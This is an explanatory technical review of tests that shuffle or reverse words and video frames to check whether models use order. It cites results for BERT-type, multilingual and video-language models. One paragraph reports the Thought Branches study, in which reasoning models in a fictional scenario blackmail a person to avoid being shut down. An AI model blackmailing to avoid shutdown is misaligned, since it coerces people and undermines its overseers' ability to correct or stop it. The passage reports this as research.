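| Random content | Replace both passages with text from another review | The model would score as well without these passages |

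The most direct way to estimate the effect of losing structure is to compare it with a control swap that damages the input equally but keeps its structure. Suppose accuracy is 90% on intact inputs, 82% after the control swap and 60% after the swap that destroys the structure. Then 8 of the 30 points lost could come from general disruption, and the other 22 are better evidence that the structure mattered.

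This calculation assumes that the two changes are equally disruptive, which is hard to ensure. Song and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds and retrained the classifier. It reached 62% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 5% when they formed a single block. Moving the same number of words therefore doesn't guarantee equal damage, so it is also worth comparing the probabilities a language model assigns to the two altered texts.

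*VERS* (2026) used a matched control inside a model. The researchers obtained a text description of a reasoning model's internal state, edited the description to express doubt, converted both versions back into internal values, and added the difference to the state. The share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt rose from 8.8% to 35.1%. A random change of the same size gave 6.5%, so the meaning of the edit caused the increase. The researchers kept the change small because at larger sizes even the control edits suppressed doubt. A tester who shuffles text can likewise vary the amount of disruption to find a level at which the control has little effect.

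A steady decline as shuffling gets finer doesn't by itself show that lost structure is the cause. Finer shuffling destroys more order, but in the experiments of Suresh and colleagues it also activated more unrelated concepts, so either lost structure or unfamiliar input could produce the decline. The control therefore has to be run alongside the test at each level of shuffling.

Testers need paraphrases because language models sometimes respond to changes that people would hardly notice. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites work in which differences in spacing, capitals or punctuation altered the output, and recommends measuring this sensitivity separately. To test word order, a tester can rewrite "The guard arrested the thief" as "The thief was arrested by the guard". This swaps the nouns but keeps the meaning, and the sentence is still grammatical, so a model that uses grammar should still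 answer "the thief" when asked who was arrested.

Filtering shuffled texts for fluency can weaken the test, because the texts that pass may be those in which most of the phrases survived by chance. Some tests of corrupted reasoning steps include such a filter. Reversing a video clip keeps neighbouring frames together, so it looks less strange than shuffling the frames.

Comparing scrambled input with random content shows how much the model still gets from the scrambled material. In O'Connor and Andreas's experiment, the model predicted the 256 tokens nearest the altered text better from that text's shuffled words than from an intact passage on the same subject, so the shuffled words must have supplied more than the general topic. For tokens farther away, the intact passage was more useful.

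A switch to the specific answer the tester predicted is harder to attribute to confusion than a drop in performance, but this evidence still has limits when the tester edits a model's internal values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying part of one normal internal state into another can produce a state that never occurs naturally, just as combining one person's height with another's weight may describe a body that nobody has. Often this is harmless because later computation ignores the difference. In other cases, the unnatural state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't, and this pathway can produce the predicted answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses how to tell these cases apart, which is hard because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeeded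 for the right reason.

### When the answer doesn't change

Unfamiliar input explains a drop in score much better than it explains an unchanged score. It should make a model wrong more often, and it is hard to see how it could repeatedly lead a model to the right answer. If a model scores 75% on shuffled sentences and 50% on the question alone, it must be using some information in the shuffled words. When the score is unchanged, controls for unfamiliarity therefore matter less, and the tester should check for redundancy and leftover cues instead.

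This reply works when accuracy stays well above the baseline. It is weaker when the tester counts only unchanged answers, because a model given unfamiliar input may default to an answer it often gives, which may happen to match its original one. *From Plausible to Actionable* mentions models that still assign a sentiment to a text after all the words that express sentiment are removed.

Unfamiliar inputs can also raise a model's confidence. Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that would preserve a model's confidence in its original answer when everything else was missing. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the best sets they found left an ordinary model about 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. The best sets left a model trained on damaged inputs about 15 points less confident. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences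 to unfamiliarity, which makes it easier to find inputs that push confidence to an extreme. A tester who shuffles at random isn't searching for such inputs, so the effect should be smaller. But choosing the shuffle that best preserves the answer would risk the same problem.

When a model reasons in writing, it may ignore an edit that doesn't fit. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or another context, barely changed the rate of blackmail on average. They also had the model continue its own reasoning many times and selected continuations with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some kinds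 of sentence eliminated blackmail. About a quarter of the sentences inserted from outside had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11% of the model's own. A tester who used only handwritten sentences could have concluded that doubt doesn't influence the decision.

If the tester asks for a new explanation of the altered input, a poor one may also be weak evidence of how faithful the model's explanations are on ordinary inputs. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports sharp rises in unfaithful reasoning on unfamiliar problems, though it compares different sets of problems, not intact and scrambled versions of the same ones.

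More natural edits reduce both kinds of error. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to make realistic changes to a question, whereas earlier studies deleted words or replaced them at random. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that text written by a model may contain hidden patterns that the tested model can exploit. A tester who uses such rewrites should therefore also have the second model rewrite the input while keeping the relevant structure, and compare the two rewritten versions.

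## Shuffling words in text

In 2021, several groups reported that language models did surprisingly well on text with shuffled words. The models seemed to barely need word order, but the groups shuffled the text at different stages, so their experiments tested different things.

The models were BERT and related models, which are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to fill in hidden words in a large collection of text. In fine-tuning, it learns one task from labelled examples. Gupta et al. and Sinha, Parthasarathi et al. mainly shuffled the words in text given to trained models. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia et al. shuffled the words in the pretraining text instead.

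| Experiment | Pretraining text | Fine-tuning text | Test text | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gupta and colleagues, main experiment; Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues | intact | intact | shuffled | Do a finished model's answers depend on word order? |
| Gupta and colleagues, second experiment | intact | shuffled | intact | Can a model learn the task without word order? |
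| Sinha, Jia and colleagues | shuffled | intact | intact | Does a model need word order in pretraining? |

Only shuffling at test time comes close to testing whether a model uses the reason it states. Experiments that shuffle words during training, like those that retrain image classifiers, mainly show what the tasks require.

### Shuffling at test time

Gupta and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, on three kinds of task. In natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two texts mean the same thing. In sentiment classification, it decides whether a film review is positive or negative. The table shows how often the model gave the same answer after the researchers changed the word order, on one dataset for each kind of task.

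| Operation | Inference (MNLI) | Paraphrase (QQP) | Sentiment (SST-2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle | 79.4% | 88.4% | 84.8% |
| Sort alphabetically | 79.1% | 88.3% | 83.3% |
| Reverse | 76.9% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| Expected from random guessing | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |

The model also gave its chosen label a high probability, averaging about 95% on MNLI across all nine destructive transformations, some of which deleted or replaced words. Crowd workers doing the inference task on the same kinds of damaged input chose the correct label 35% of the time, compared with 77% for intact inputs. In the tasks with two texts, though, Gupta and colleagues altered only one of them, so the model still received one intact sentence.

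Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues shuffled both the premise and the hypothesis of each MNLI example, making 100 versions in which no word kept its original position. They gave these to a larger RoBERTa model, which had labelled 90.6% of the intact examples correctly. For 98.7% of examples, the model labelled at least one of the 100 shuffled versions correctly.

The 98.7% figure shows that shuffling the words changed some of the model's answers. A model that ignored word order would give all 100 shuffled versions the same label as the original, so it could not exceed 90.6%. A high figure is also easy to reach by chance, since a program that guessed at random among three labels would almost certainly hit the correct one at least once in 100 tries.

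When the model was right on the intact example, it was also right on 70.7% of the shuffled versions. When it was wrong on the intact example but right on at least one shuffled version, it was right on 38.3% of the shuffled versions. These figures imply an accuracy of about 67% on shuffled text and an order sensitivity of about 23 points. The model kept roughly 60% of its advantage over guessing. On three harder inference datasets, where guessing would give 33%, it was right on only 39% to 48% of the shuffled versions of examples it had originally got right.

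The comparison with people also needs care, because Sinha and colleagues tested people only on shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. Two experts scored 58% and 38% on 200 such pairs. On the half whose intact versions RoBERTa had also labelled correctly, the better expert scored 65%, not far below the model's 70.7% average over all shuffles of such examples.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the result came from shuffles that happened to keep neighbouring words together. The model did better when more of the original word pairs survived, but it still labelled 66% of the shuffled versions correctly in the group with the fewest surviving pairs. It also did better when words landed next to the kinds of words that usually surround them, such as a noun next to an adjective. The researchers suggest that the models may partly reconstruct the sentence from what they have learned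 about each word's usual neighbours.

Both groups found that models could easily learn to treat shuffled text differently. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa again, also training it to be as uncertain as possible about one shuffled version of each example. Its accuracy on intact text didn't fall, but the share of examples with at least one shuffle that it labelled correctly dropped from 98.4% to 32.8%. Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label to the MNLI task, and the retrained model applied it to 97% of damaged inputs. These retrained models are different from the ones that kept their answers, but their success suggests that the original models had access to word order and that ordinary fine-tuning did little to train them to reject shuffled sentences.

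### Shuffling in training

In their second experiment, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa only on shuffled examples and tested it on intact ones. On film reviews it reached 92.0% accuracy, compared with 94.0% after normal fine-tuning. On MNLI it reached about 97% of its normal accuracy. A model can therefore learn most of what it needs for these datasets from vocabulary alone, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence that it understands grammar.

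Sinha, Jia and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa models from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words in each sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned and tested them on intact text. The table includes PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning, and RTE, a small inference dataset.

| Pretraining | QQP | RTE | PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact text | 91.3% | 73.6% | 94.5% |
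| Shuffled in groups of up to four words | 91.4% | 70.9% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled word by word | 91.0% | 68.5% | 89.7% |
| Random words, drawn by frequency | 85.6% | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Intact text, but no position codes | 87.8% | 54.8% | 57.2% |

Shuffling the words in every sentence lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points on average. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly benefited from learning which words occur together, and that word order matters little in pretraining if the model can learn about it in fine-tuning.

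Shuffling the fine-tuning text as well clearly lowered accuracy on RTE and PAWS. The finished models in the table therefore did use word order on these tasks, and those pretrained on shuffled text had learned much of what they needed from a relatively small number of intact examples. A low score for "order in pretraining" is thus not evidence against a finished model's explanation that it relied on order.

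The models pretrained on shuffled text also did badly when they had no fine-tuning to help them catch up. In one test, models had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are/is". The model pretrained on intact text chose correctly 91% of the time and the one pretrained on shuffled text 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Order that survives the shuffle

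In the last row of the PAWS table, a model that read intact sentences but had no position codes did far worse than one that had position codes but read only shuffled sentences. This seems odd at first, because it is hard to see how the position codes helped if the shuffled text contained no order.

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) found in *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* that models pretrained on shuffled text retained information about word order. The shuffled text still contained some order because the earlier experimenters had shuffled whole words before the software split them into tokens. A long word such as "typesetting" may become several tokens, which stay together and in the right order wherever the word ends up. From such words a model can still learn what it means for one token to follow another.

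Splitting words into tokens before shuffling removes this leftover cue, but it also destroys the longer words, which are part of the content. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that large models could still find most answers in written reasoning after its words were shuffled, but almost none after its tokens were shuffled. Token shuffling is the right control for a claim that a model was trained without any order. Shuffling whole words is better for testing a claim that a finished model used grammar, because after a token shuffle, a changed answer may only mean that the model could no longer read the words.

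Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, studied this difference systematically. They altered the test text of GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, in about 50 ways, and moved words, parts of words or single characters. They then measured the damage in two ways. Local damage is the loss of pairs of adjacent characters. Global damage is the average distance that characters moved, as a share of the text's length:

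displacement = (1/k²) Σ |new position of character j − old position of character j|,

where k is the number of characters. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, the value for a text spelled backwards.

| Version of "The scholar is typesetting." | Adjacent pairs kept (score from 0 to 1) | Displacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "scholar typesetting is The." | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig." | 0.32 | 0.04 |

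Shuffling words moves characters a long way but leaves nearly all adjacent character pairs intact. Swapping neighbouring characters moves them only a short way but breaks many of those pairs. Across several kinds of model, accuracy correlated strongly with the share of adjacent pairs preserved and only weakly with how far characters moved. Models that read text one character at a time showed the same pattern, so broken tokens can't be the whole explanation. In *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2022), the pattern broadly held in more than 120 languages.

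"Local order" in this finding mostly means spelling, though it is easily misread as the order of neighbouring words. Clouâtre and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough structure to recognise the words, and that it can do much of GLUE by knowing which words are present. Their result therefore explains why shuffling words does less harm than shuffling characters, but it doesn't show that a model uses subjects and objects when its explanation refers to them.

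### When the words give away the order

Other replies concern the sentences themselves. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* introduced a procedure that searches for the order of a given set of words that a language model rates most probable. Malkin and colleagues used it on GLUE and several genres of English, and found that the words of a sentence can rarely be rearranged into one with a substantially different meaning. "The guard arrested the thief" is unusual because swapping its nouns gives another grammatical sentence. This helps explain why items that need word order are so rare in ordinary text.

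Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, tried to measure redundancy sentence by sentence. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how probable a sentence is before and after someone has seen its shuffled words. For a sentence s and a shuffled version t,

PMI(s; t) = log₂ [ p(s | t) / p(s) ].

Here p(s) is the probability of the sentence among all sentences, and p(s | t) is its probability given the shuffled words. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Its average over all sentences and shuffles is the mutual information between intact and shuffled text.

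Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy estimated these probabilities with two versions of a language model called T5, since the exact values are unknown. They used an ordinary version to estimate p(s). For p(s | t), they trained another version to put shuffled sentences back in order, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with six shuffles of each.

Two of their examples show how the measure works. In "Sam throws the rock", only Sam can do the throwing, so the words nearly determine the order. In "Sam beats John", either man could be the winner. The reordering model restored 94.8% of sentences of the "rock" type and 50.6% of the "John" type. Suppose, for simplicity, that each sentence has a probability of one in a million before anyone sees its words, and that the model gives the original order a probability of 0.95 for the rock and 0.5 for John. Then

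PMI(rock) = log₂ (0.95 / 0.000001) ≈ 19.86 bits,

PMI(John) = log₂ (0.5 / 0.000001) ≈ 18.93 bits.

Identifying either sentence completely would take log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.93 bits. Given the shuffled words, a reader is missing only 0.07 bits for the sentence about the rock but a full bit for the one about John, and needs that bit to tell whether Sam won.

They then tested RoBERTa on seven tasks, shuffling the words of examples it had labelled correctly to see whether it kept the same label. On SST-2, which consists of film reviews, it nearly always did, whatever the PMI. On RTE, an inference task, its consistency fell to near chance for sentences with low PMI. This fits the idea that a review's vocabulary usually indicates its sentiment, while an inference may depend on who did what. Across all tasks, higher PMI went with more consistent labels, but the evidence for this general effect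 is moderate (estimate 1.87, interval −0.09 to 3.67).

PMI also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how rare the sentence is as well as how recoverable its order is. If "Sam beats John" had a probability of one in a billion, its PMI would be 28.9 bits, far above that of the rock sentence, though its order would be just as ambiguous. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy adjusted for sentence length, but this only partly solves the problem. To measure how much the order adds, a tester could use −log₂ p(s | t), the number of missing bits, which is 0.07 for the rock sentence and 1 for "Sam beats John" at either probability.

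Some of the PMI values were negative, which can't happen with exact probabilities. Knowing which words a sentence contains rules out every sentence made of other words, so it can only make the original more probable. The negative values reflect errors by the models that estimated the probabilities. For example, when reordering the words of a statement that the number of "consumers who said jobs are difficult to find" had jumped to 32, the reordering model produced a statement about 32 consumers who jumped.

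Even with perfect estimates, the measure would predict when an answer stays the same after shuffling, but not whether the model restored the order or relied on vocabulary. This is because the sentences whose order a model could restore are largely the ones where it could answer from vocabulary alone.

### Recent results that point the other way

Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, found that shuffling words almost completely destroyed two multilingual models' ability to recover a hidden word. They tested mBERT and XLM-R without fine-tuning, hiding one content word in each sentence, such as "analyzed" in "the scientist analyzed the books yesterday".

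| Language | mBERT, intact | mBERT, shuffled | XLM-R, intact | XLM-R, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 21.9% | 1.6% | 30.3% | 0.6% |
| German | 14.3% | 1.3% | 33.8% | 1.3% |
| Spanish | 25.1% | 1.3% | 33.8% | 1.3% |
| Russian | 27.6% | 0.8% | 29.3% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 44.3% | 2.3% | 32.5% | 2.5% |

Shuffling the words reduced the models' accuracy by 91% to 98%. Even when Feldman and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the hidden word was among the model's top five guesses, accuracy on shuffled text never exceeded 6.7%. Accuracy fell no less in Russian than in the other languages, even though Russian word endings show which noun is the subject and which is the object.

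Milder changes reduced accuracy less. In English, shuffling only the content words reduced mBERT's accuracy to 12.3%, and swapping words with others that depend on them grammatically, such as a verb and its object, reduced it to 6.0%. The amount of disruption could explain much of this difference, because the swaps moved 46% of the words and the content-word shuffle moved only 16%. The lower accuracy after the swaps is therefore not clear evidence that grammatical relations matter most.

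Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared the internal values of 16 models, from BERT-type models to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They measured how far apart each pair of sentences was in one model's internal values, did the same for a second model, and correlated the two sets of distances. A high score means that the two models represent the same sentences as similar. With intact sentences, the average score was 0.47. When one of the two models received paraphrases instead, the score fell only to 0.44, but with scrambled sentences it fell to 0.22. The effect of scrambling was small in the first layer and grew through the middle layers, which suggests that the models combine words with their order over successive layers.

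These results are compatible with those from 2021 because the experiments use different tasks. A model needs only one bit of information to label a film review, and a word such as "tedious" may supply it whatever the word order. Recovering a hidden word means choosing among many thousands, and the answer isn't in the text. The shuffled remaining words may show that the sentence is about science, but not whether the gap needs a verb or a noun. Shuffling can also change a model's internal values a lot without moving them across the boundary between "positive" and "negative".

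Fine-tuning adds to the difference. RoBERTa had learned which words go with which labels in each task, while mBERT and XLM-R had only their general training. Feldman and colleagues say their results may not predict how fine-tuned models behave. The 2021 models were also sensitive to word order, since RoBERTa lost about 23 points on shuffled MNLI.

The recent results do not prove, however, that models use grammar. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their shuffles both remove order and produce ill-formed text, which again raises the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In a more telling comparison, Wu and Khosla changed "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" for one of the models, and the agreement score barely moved. The sentence was still normal English, and the only thing lost was who advised whom. This suggests that much of the drop from 0.47 to 0.22 came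 from something other than the loss of these roles.

This result doesn't show that the models failed to represent the roles. Wu and Khosla averaged each model's internal values over all the words in a sentence, so two sentences about presidents and doctors will be closer to each other than to a sentence about bicycles. A small difference between the two could still determine a model's answer to "who gave the advice?", so a tester would have to ask the model that question.

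### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards. Larger models may be better at repairing damaged text, which would make an unchanged answer harder to interpret. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 still did fairly well on reasoning tasks after researchers had scrambled a large fraction of the words.

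Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, tested directly whether models can restore shuffled text. They used 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean because each has only one acceptable order, whereas a shuffled sentence often has several. They gave twelve models every wrong order of each expression and asked for the original and its meaning.

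Without written reasoning, the best model restored 31% of the expressions, and GPT-4o restored 23%. Guessing among the 24 possible orders would give about 4%, so the models had some limited ability. They often gave a suitable meaning but got the order wrong. This suggests that a model can understand scrambled text without being able to write down the original, so a correct answer may not mean that the model repaired the text.

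DeepSeek-V3.2 restored 62% of the expressions when it wrote a line of reasoning first, compared with 20% when it did not. A shuffling test that allows reasoning may therefore measure a model's skill at unscrambling the input as well as its use of order.

Four-character expressions are a narrow test, and these models are at least a generation behind the leading ones. Newer models may well restore far more shuffled text. Pairs of sentences with the same words but different correct answers are a better test for them than shuffled sentences, because neither sentence in a pair needs restoring.

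### When order shouldn't matter

In all the tests so far, the order carries information, at least in principle, and a good reader would use it. In a logical argument, however, the order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them. For example, "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A" together imply C in any order. A model that changes its answer when someone reorders the premises is making a mistake.

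Chen, Chi and colleagues wrote problems of this kind with invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked models to prove a conclusion step by step. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole proof was valid. They measured the order of the rules with τ, which is 1 when the rules appear in the order the proof uses them, −1 when they appear in reverse, and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The results below are for 200 problems that each needed 12 rules.

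| Order of the rules (τ) | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (same as the proof) | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% |
| −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.0% | 57.5% |

Both models did best when the rules appeared in the order the proof uses them. GPT-4-turbo lost 12 to 21 points with any other order, and PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved further from the proof's. The most common error was inventing a fact. Chen, Chi and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to use rules in the order they appear, which may lead a model to make up the fact it needs when the next rule doesn't apply yet. Adding irrelevant rules made the effect of order larger.

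They found a similar effect in school mathematics, where they reordered the sentences of 220 problems and checked that the correct answer stayed the same. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. That drop probably overstates the usual effect, because they searched for orders that made a model fail and based their rewrites on these. In one problem, a man withdraws fifty 20-dollar bills and loses ten of them on the way home. When the sentence about the loss came last, all four models got the problem wrong, and one of them subtracted the ten bills at the end of its calculation. The models in these experiments are from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

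Reordering premises tests a stated reason in the opposite way from shuffling words. If a model's explanation cites grammar, an answer that stays the same after the words are shuffled counts against the explanation. But if the explanation cites a list of rules and not their order, the answer should stay the same when the rules are reordered. A changed answer then suggests that the order influenced the result and that the explanation omitted this. Unfamiliar input is also a less plausible cause of the change than it is with shuffled words, since every rule is still a well-formed sentence.

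## Shuffling and reversing video frames

Shuffling the frames of a video, like shuffling the words of a sentence, keeps every piece of the input but removes the original order. Researchers do this to test claims that video-language models, which answer written questions about videos, follow motion or the order of events. They also reverse the frames, which is often more informative because a reversed video usually has its own correct answer.

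### Small losses after shuffling

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* compares eight video-language models with two classifiers trained to recognise emotions in faces. The table shows accuracy on 700 clips, split equally among seven emotions, so guessing would give 14%.

| Model | True order | Shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAE-DFER (specialist) | 60.9% | 52.3% |
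| HiCMAE (specialist) | 62.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 58.4% | 58.7% |
| InternVL-3.0 | 53.6% | 52.1% |
| EmotionQwen | 53.3% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 46.1% | 46.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 34.7% | 33.1% |
| Video-LLaVA | 28.0% | 25.7% |

The specialists lost about 9 points each, and the video-language models lost 1.4 points on average. The specialists serve as a control. Their losses suggest that frame order carries some information about the emotion, and that the video-language models mostly didn't use it. The losses may overstate how much information it carries, because the specialists learned from smooth clips, and a face that jumps between expressions is unfamiliar input. Even the specialists kept most of their accuracy, so the emotion in most of these clips can be recognized without frame order.

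The paper concludes that the video-language models treat a video as an unordered bag of frames, but it also describes a sampling problem that could explain the result. Some facial expressions last only a quarter to half a second, and the models received roughly one frame per second, so an expression can come and go between two sampled frames. The order of the frames can't reveal an expression that none of them shows. Across this set and a second one with 11 emotions, the models' accuracy fell in 12 of 16 comparisons and rose in three, so some of them may use order a little.

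Sadhu and Cooper tested whether four open models did better when video frames were in their true order. They ran 41 evaluations, some before and some after further training. In 38 of them, the 95% interval for the advantage of true order included zero. The three exceptions are not many more than the two or so that chance alone would produce.

However, these intervals were wide, with a median width of 10.2 points. An interval of that width centred on zero runs from about −5 to 5, so it can't rule out a 5-point advantage. Sadhu and Cooper warn that an interval containing zero "is not an equivalence result".

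The 41 estimates are more informative taken together. The advantage of true frame order was positive in 22, negative in 17 and exactly zero in two. If true order had been worth 5 points in every evaluation, nearly all the estimates should have been positive. The evaluations aren't independent, because they share questions and starting models, but they suggest that the typical advantage on these questions was small. They can't show how the models would do on questions that require frame order, because Sadhu and Cooper didn't check whether shuffling had made the answers unrecoverable.

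Their experiment also shows why higher accuracy after training is weak evidence that a model has learned about time. They trained models by rewarding correct answers to questions about CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects, and then tested the models on 105 other CLEVRER questions. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Model | Training | True order | Shuffled | No frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
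| Qwen3-VL-8B | before | 37.1% | 40.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | after | 41.9% | 42.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | before | 16.2% | 20.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | after | 35.2% | 22.9% | 24.8% |

The larger model gained 10.5 points without frames but only 4.8 with frames in true order. Without frames, both models started well below chance, so part of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected format. Sadhu and Cooper list this as a possible cause, along with learned preferences for certain answers and inference from the question's wording.

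The smaller model gained 19 points with frames in true order and only 3 with shuffled frames, as we would expect if it had learned to use order. This is one of the three exceptions. The interval for the advantage of true order after training runs from 2.7 to 22.0 points, but one such result among so many comparisons is not strong evidence.

### Questions that need the order

How much shuffling lowers a score depends heavily on the questions. Rahman measured accuracy on inputs with progressively more information, from blank frames to a single repeated frame to the full video, and on the full video with its frames shuffled. One of the two benchmarks was TempCompass, which has 410 short videos and 1,580 multiple-choice questions on five topics. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-VL 4B.

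| Topic of the question | Blank frames | One frame | Shuffled video | Full video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in an attribute | 34.0% | 28.8% | 43.4% | 78.1% |
| Order of events | 43.4% | 58.3% | 49.6% | 76.8% |
| Direction of movement | 31.3% | 34.9% | 39.7% | 50.4% |
| Speed | 35.3% | 42.3% | 49.8% | 53.0% |
| Action | 47.6% | 93.2% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

A model can nearly always recognise an action from a single frame. To say whether a background changes from pink to blue or from blue to pink, it needs frames of both colours and their order. As mentioned earlier, frame order has only a small effect on questions about speed. This is presumably because a fast car appears at widely separated positions in any order, so a model can judge its speed from the unordered frames.

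The second benchmark, TVBench, has 2,205 questions designed to be unanswerable from one frame or from shuffled frames. VBenchComp, the sorting method by Feng, Lai and colleagues described earlier, instead picks such questions out of existing benchmarks. On TVBench, shuffling lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 4B from 56.5% to 40.0%, and that of Molmo2 4B, a model from another family, from 66.2% to 38.5%. Guessing would give 31.5%.

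Shuffling the frames also makes newer and larger models less accurate on some questions. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests models on brief events, and shuffling lowered three models' accuracy by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 percentage points over 1,000 questions. The accuracy of one of these models, Qwen 3.6-27B, fell from 21.4% to 11.0% on questions that involve counting repeated events, but rose slightly, from 28.9% to 29.6%, on questions about whether an event was visible.

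The effect of shuffling frames depends as much on the model as on the questions. *ORDO* describes a method for training video models on synthetic clips whose correct labels depend on the order of the frames. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B before and after this training on TVBench and on TOMATO, another benchmark designed so that a single frame is not enough to answer the questions.

| Benchmark | Training | True order | Shuffled | Reversed |
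| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOMATO | before | 32.1% | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| TOMATO | after | 54.6% | 25.6% | 24.5% |
| TVBench | before | 56.1% | 37.6% | 28.9% |
| TVBench | after | 62.4% | 37.1% | 30.0% |

Shuffling lowered the model's TOMATO score by about 9 points before training and 29 points afterwards, though the questions were the same. A small drop can therefore mean either that the questions don't depend on frame order or that the model can't answer them even when the frames are in order. On TOMATO's questions about velocity and frequency, the model scored 15.7% before training with the frames in order, while guessing would give about 24%, so it had no useful ability for shuffling to remove. Before concluding that a model ignores order, a tester should show that some other model, or a person, does better on the same questions when the frames are in order.

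*ORDO* also gives an exact condition under which a question needs order. Let M(V) be the unordered collection of frames in a video V, let q be the question, and let c and c′ be two possible answers. The data make order necessary for choosing between the two answers if

P(M(V) | q, c) = P(M(V) | q, c′).

The condition is that any collection of frames is equally likely whichever answer is correct. A model that receives the frames without their order then can't do better than always choosing the more common answer. The simplest way to meet this condition is to include every clip and its reversal, with opposite labels such as "speeding up" and "slowing down". These pairs are the video equivalent of "The guard arrested the thief" and "The thief arrested the guard".

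This condition is easy to break by accident. If the clips of accelerating objects are shorter than the others, a model can learn to count frames. The researchers trained a control model on the same clips with the frames shuffled, and its average score on four motion benchmarks changed by less than a point. However, it answered "accelerating" or "decelerating" on 66% of TOMATO's velocity questions, up from 9%. Those answers were right 55% of the time, compared with 96% for the model trained on ordered frames.

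Poor answers also don't prove that the model failed to register the order. The researchers trained a simple classifier on Qwen3.5-9B's internal values for 164 TOMATO clips. Before the model received the special training, the classifier distinguished acceleration from deceleration with about 84% accuracy. When the model itself had to choose between the two words, it was right 52% of the time before the special training and 90% after. Before the special training, the model had apparently computed the difference but not used it in its answer.

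Information about direction can also get lost earlier, in the encoder that turns frames into internal values. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared each encoder's values for a clip with its values for the reversed clip, on a scale where 1 means the two vectors point the same way. On one set of videos, the similarity was 0.37 for the encoder V-JEPA 2 and 0.85 for the encoder VideoPrism. A later step can discard what the encoder preserves. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *RESUME* that averaging the values of all frames gives exactly the same result for a clip and its reversal. An order-sensitive classifier on the same values, however, changed its output for 75% to 86% of reversed clips.

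### What reversal adds

Questions about the order of events seldom have a correct answer after the frames are shuffled, so the tester can predict only that accuracy will fall. Reversing the frames often creates a specific new correct answer. A car that moved left now moves right, and a scene that changed from kitchen to garden now changes from garden to kitchen. The tester can therefore use the stricter flip-to-target criterion, which requires the model to switch to the new answer.

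If a model follows the direction of a video, reversing the frames should lower its accuracy more than shuffling them does, when its answers are scored against the original ones. Qwen3.5-9B showed this pattern on TVBench even before training, scoring 37.6% with shuffled frames and 28.9% with reversed ones. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models trained to judge claims about videos. Shuffling moved their accuracy on event order towards chance, and reversal pushed it below chance.

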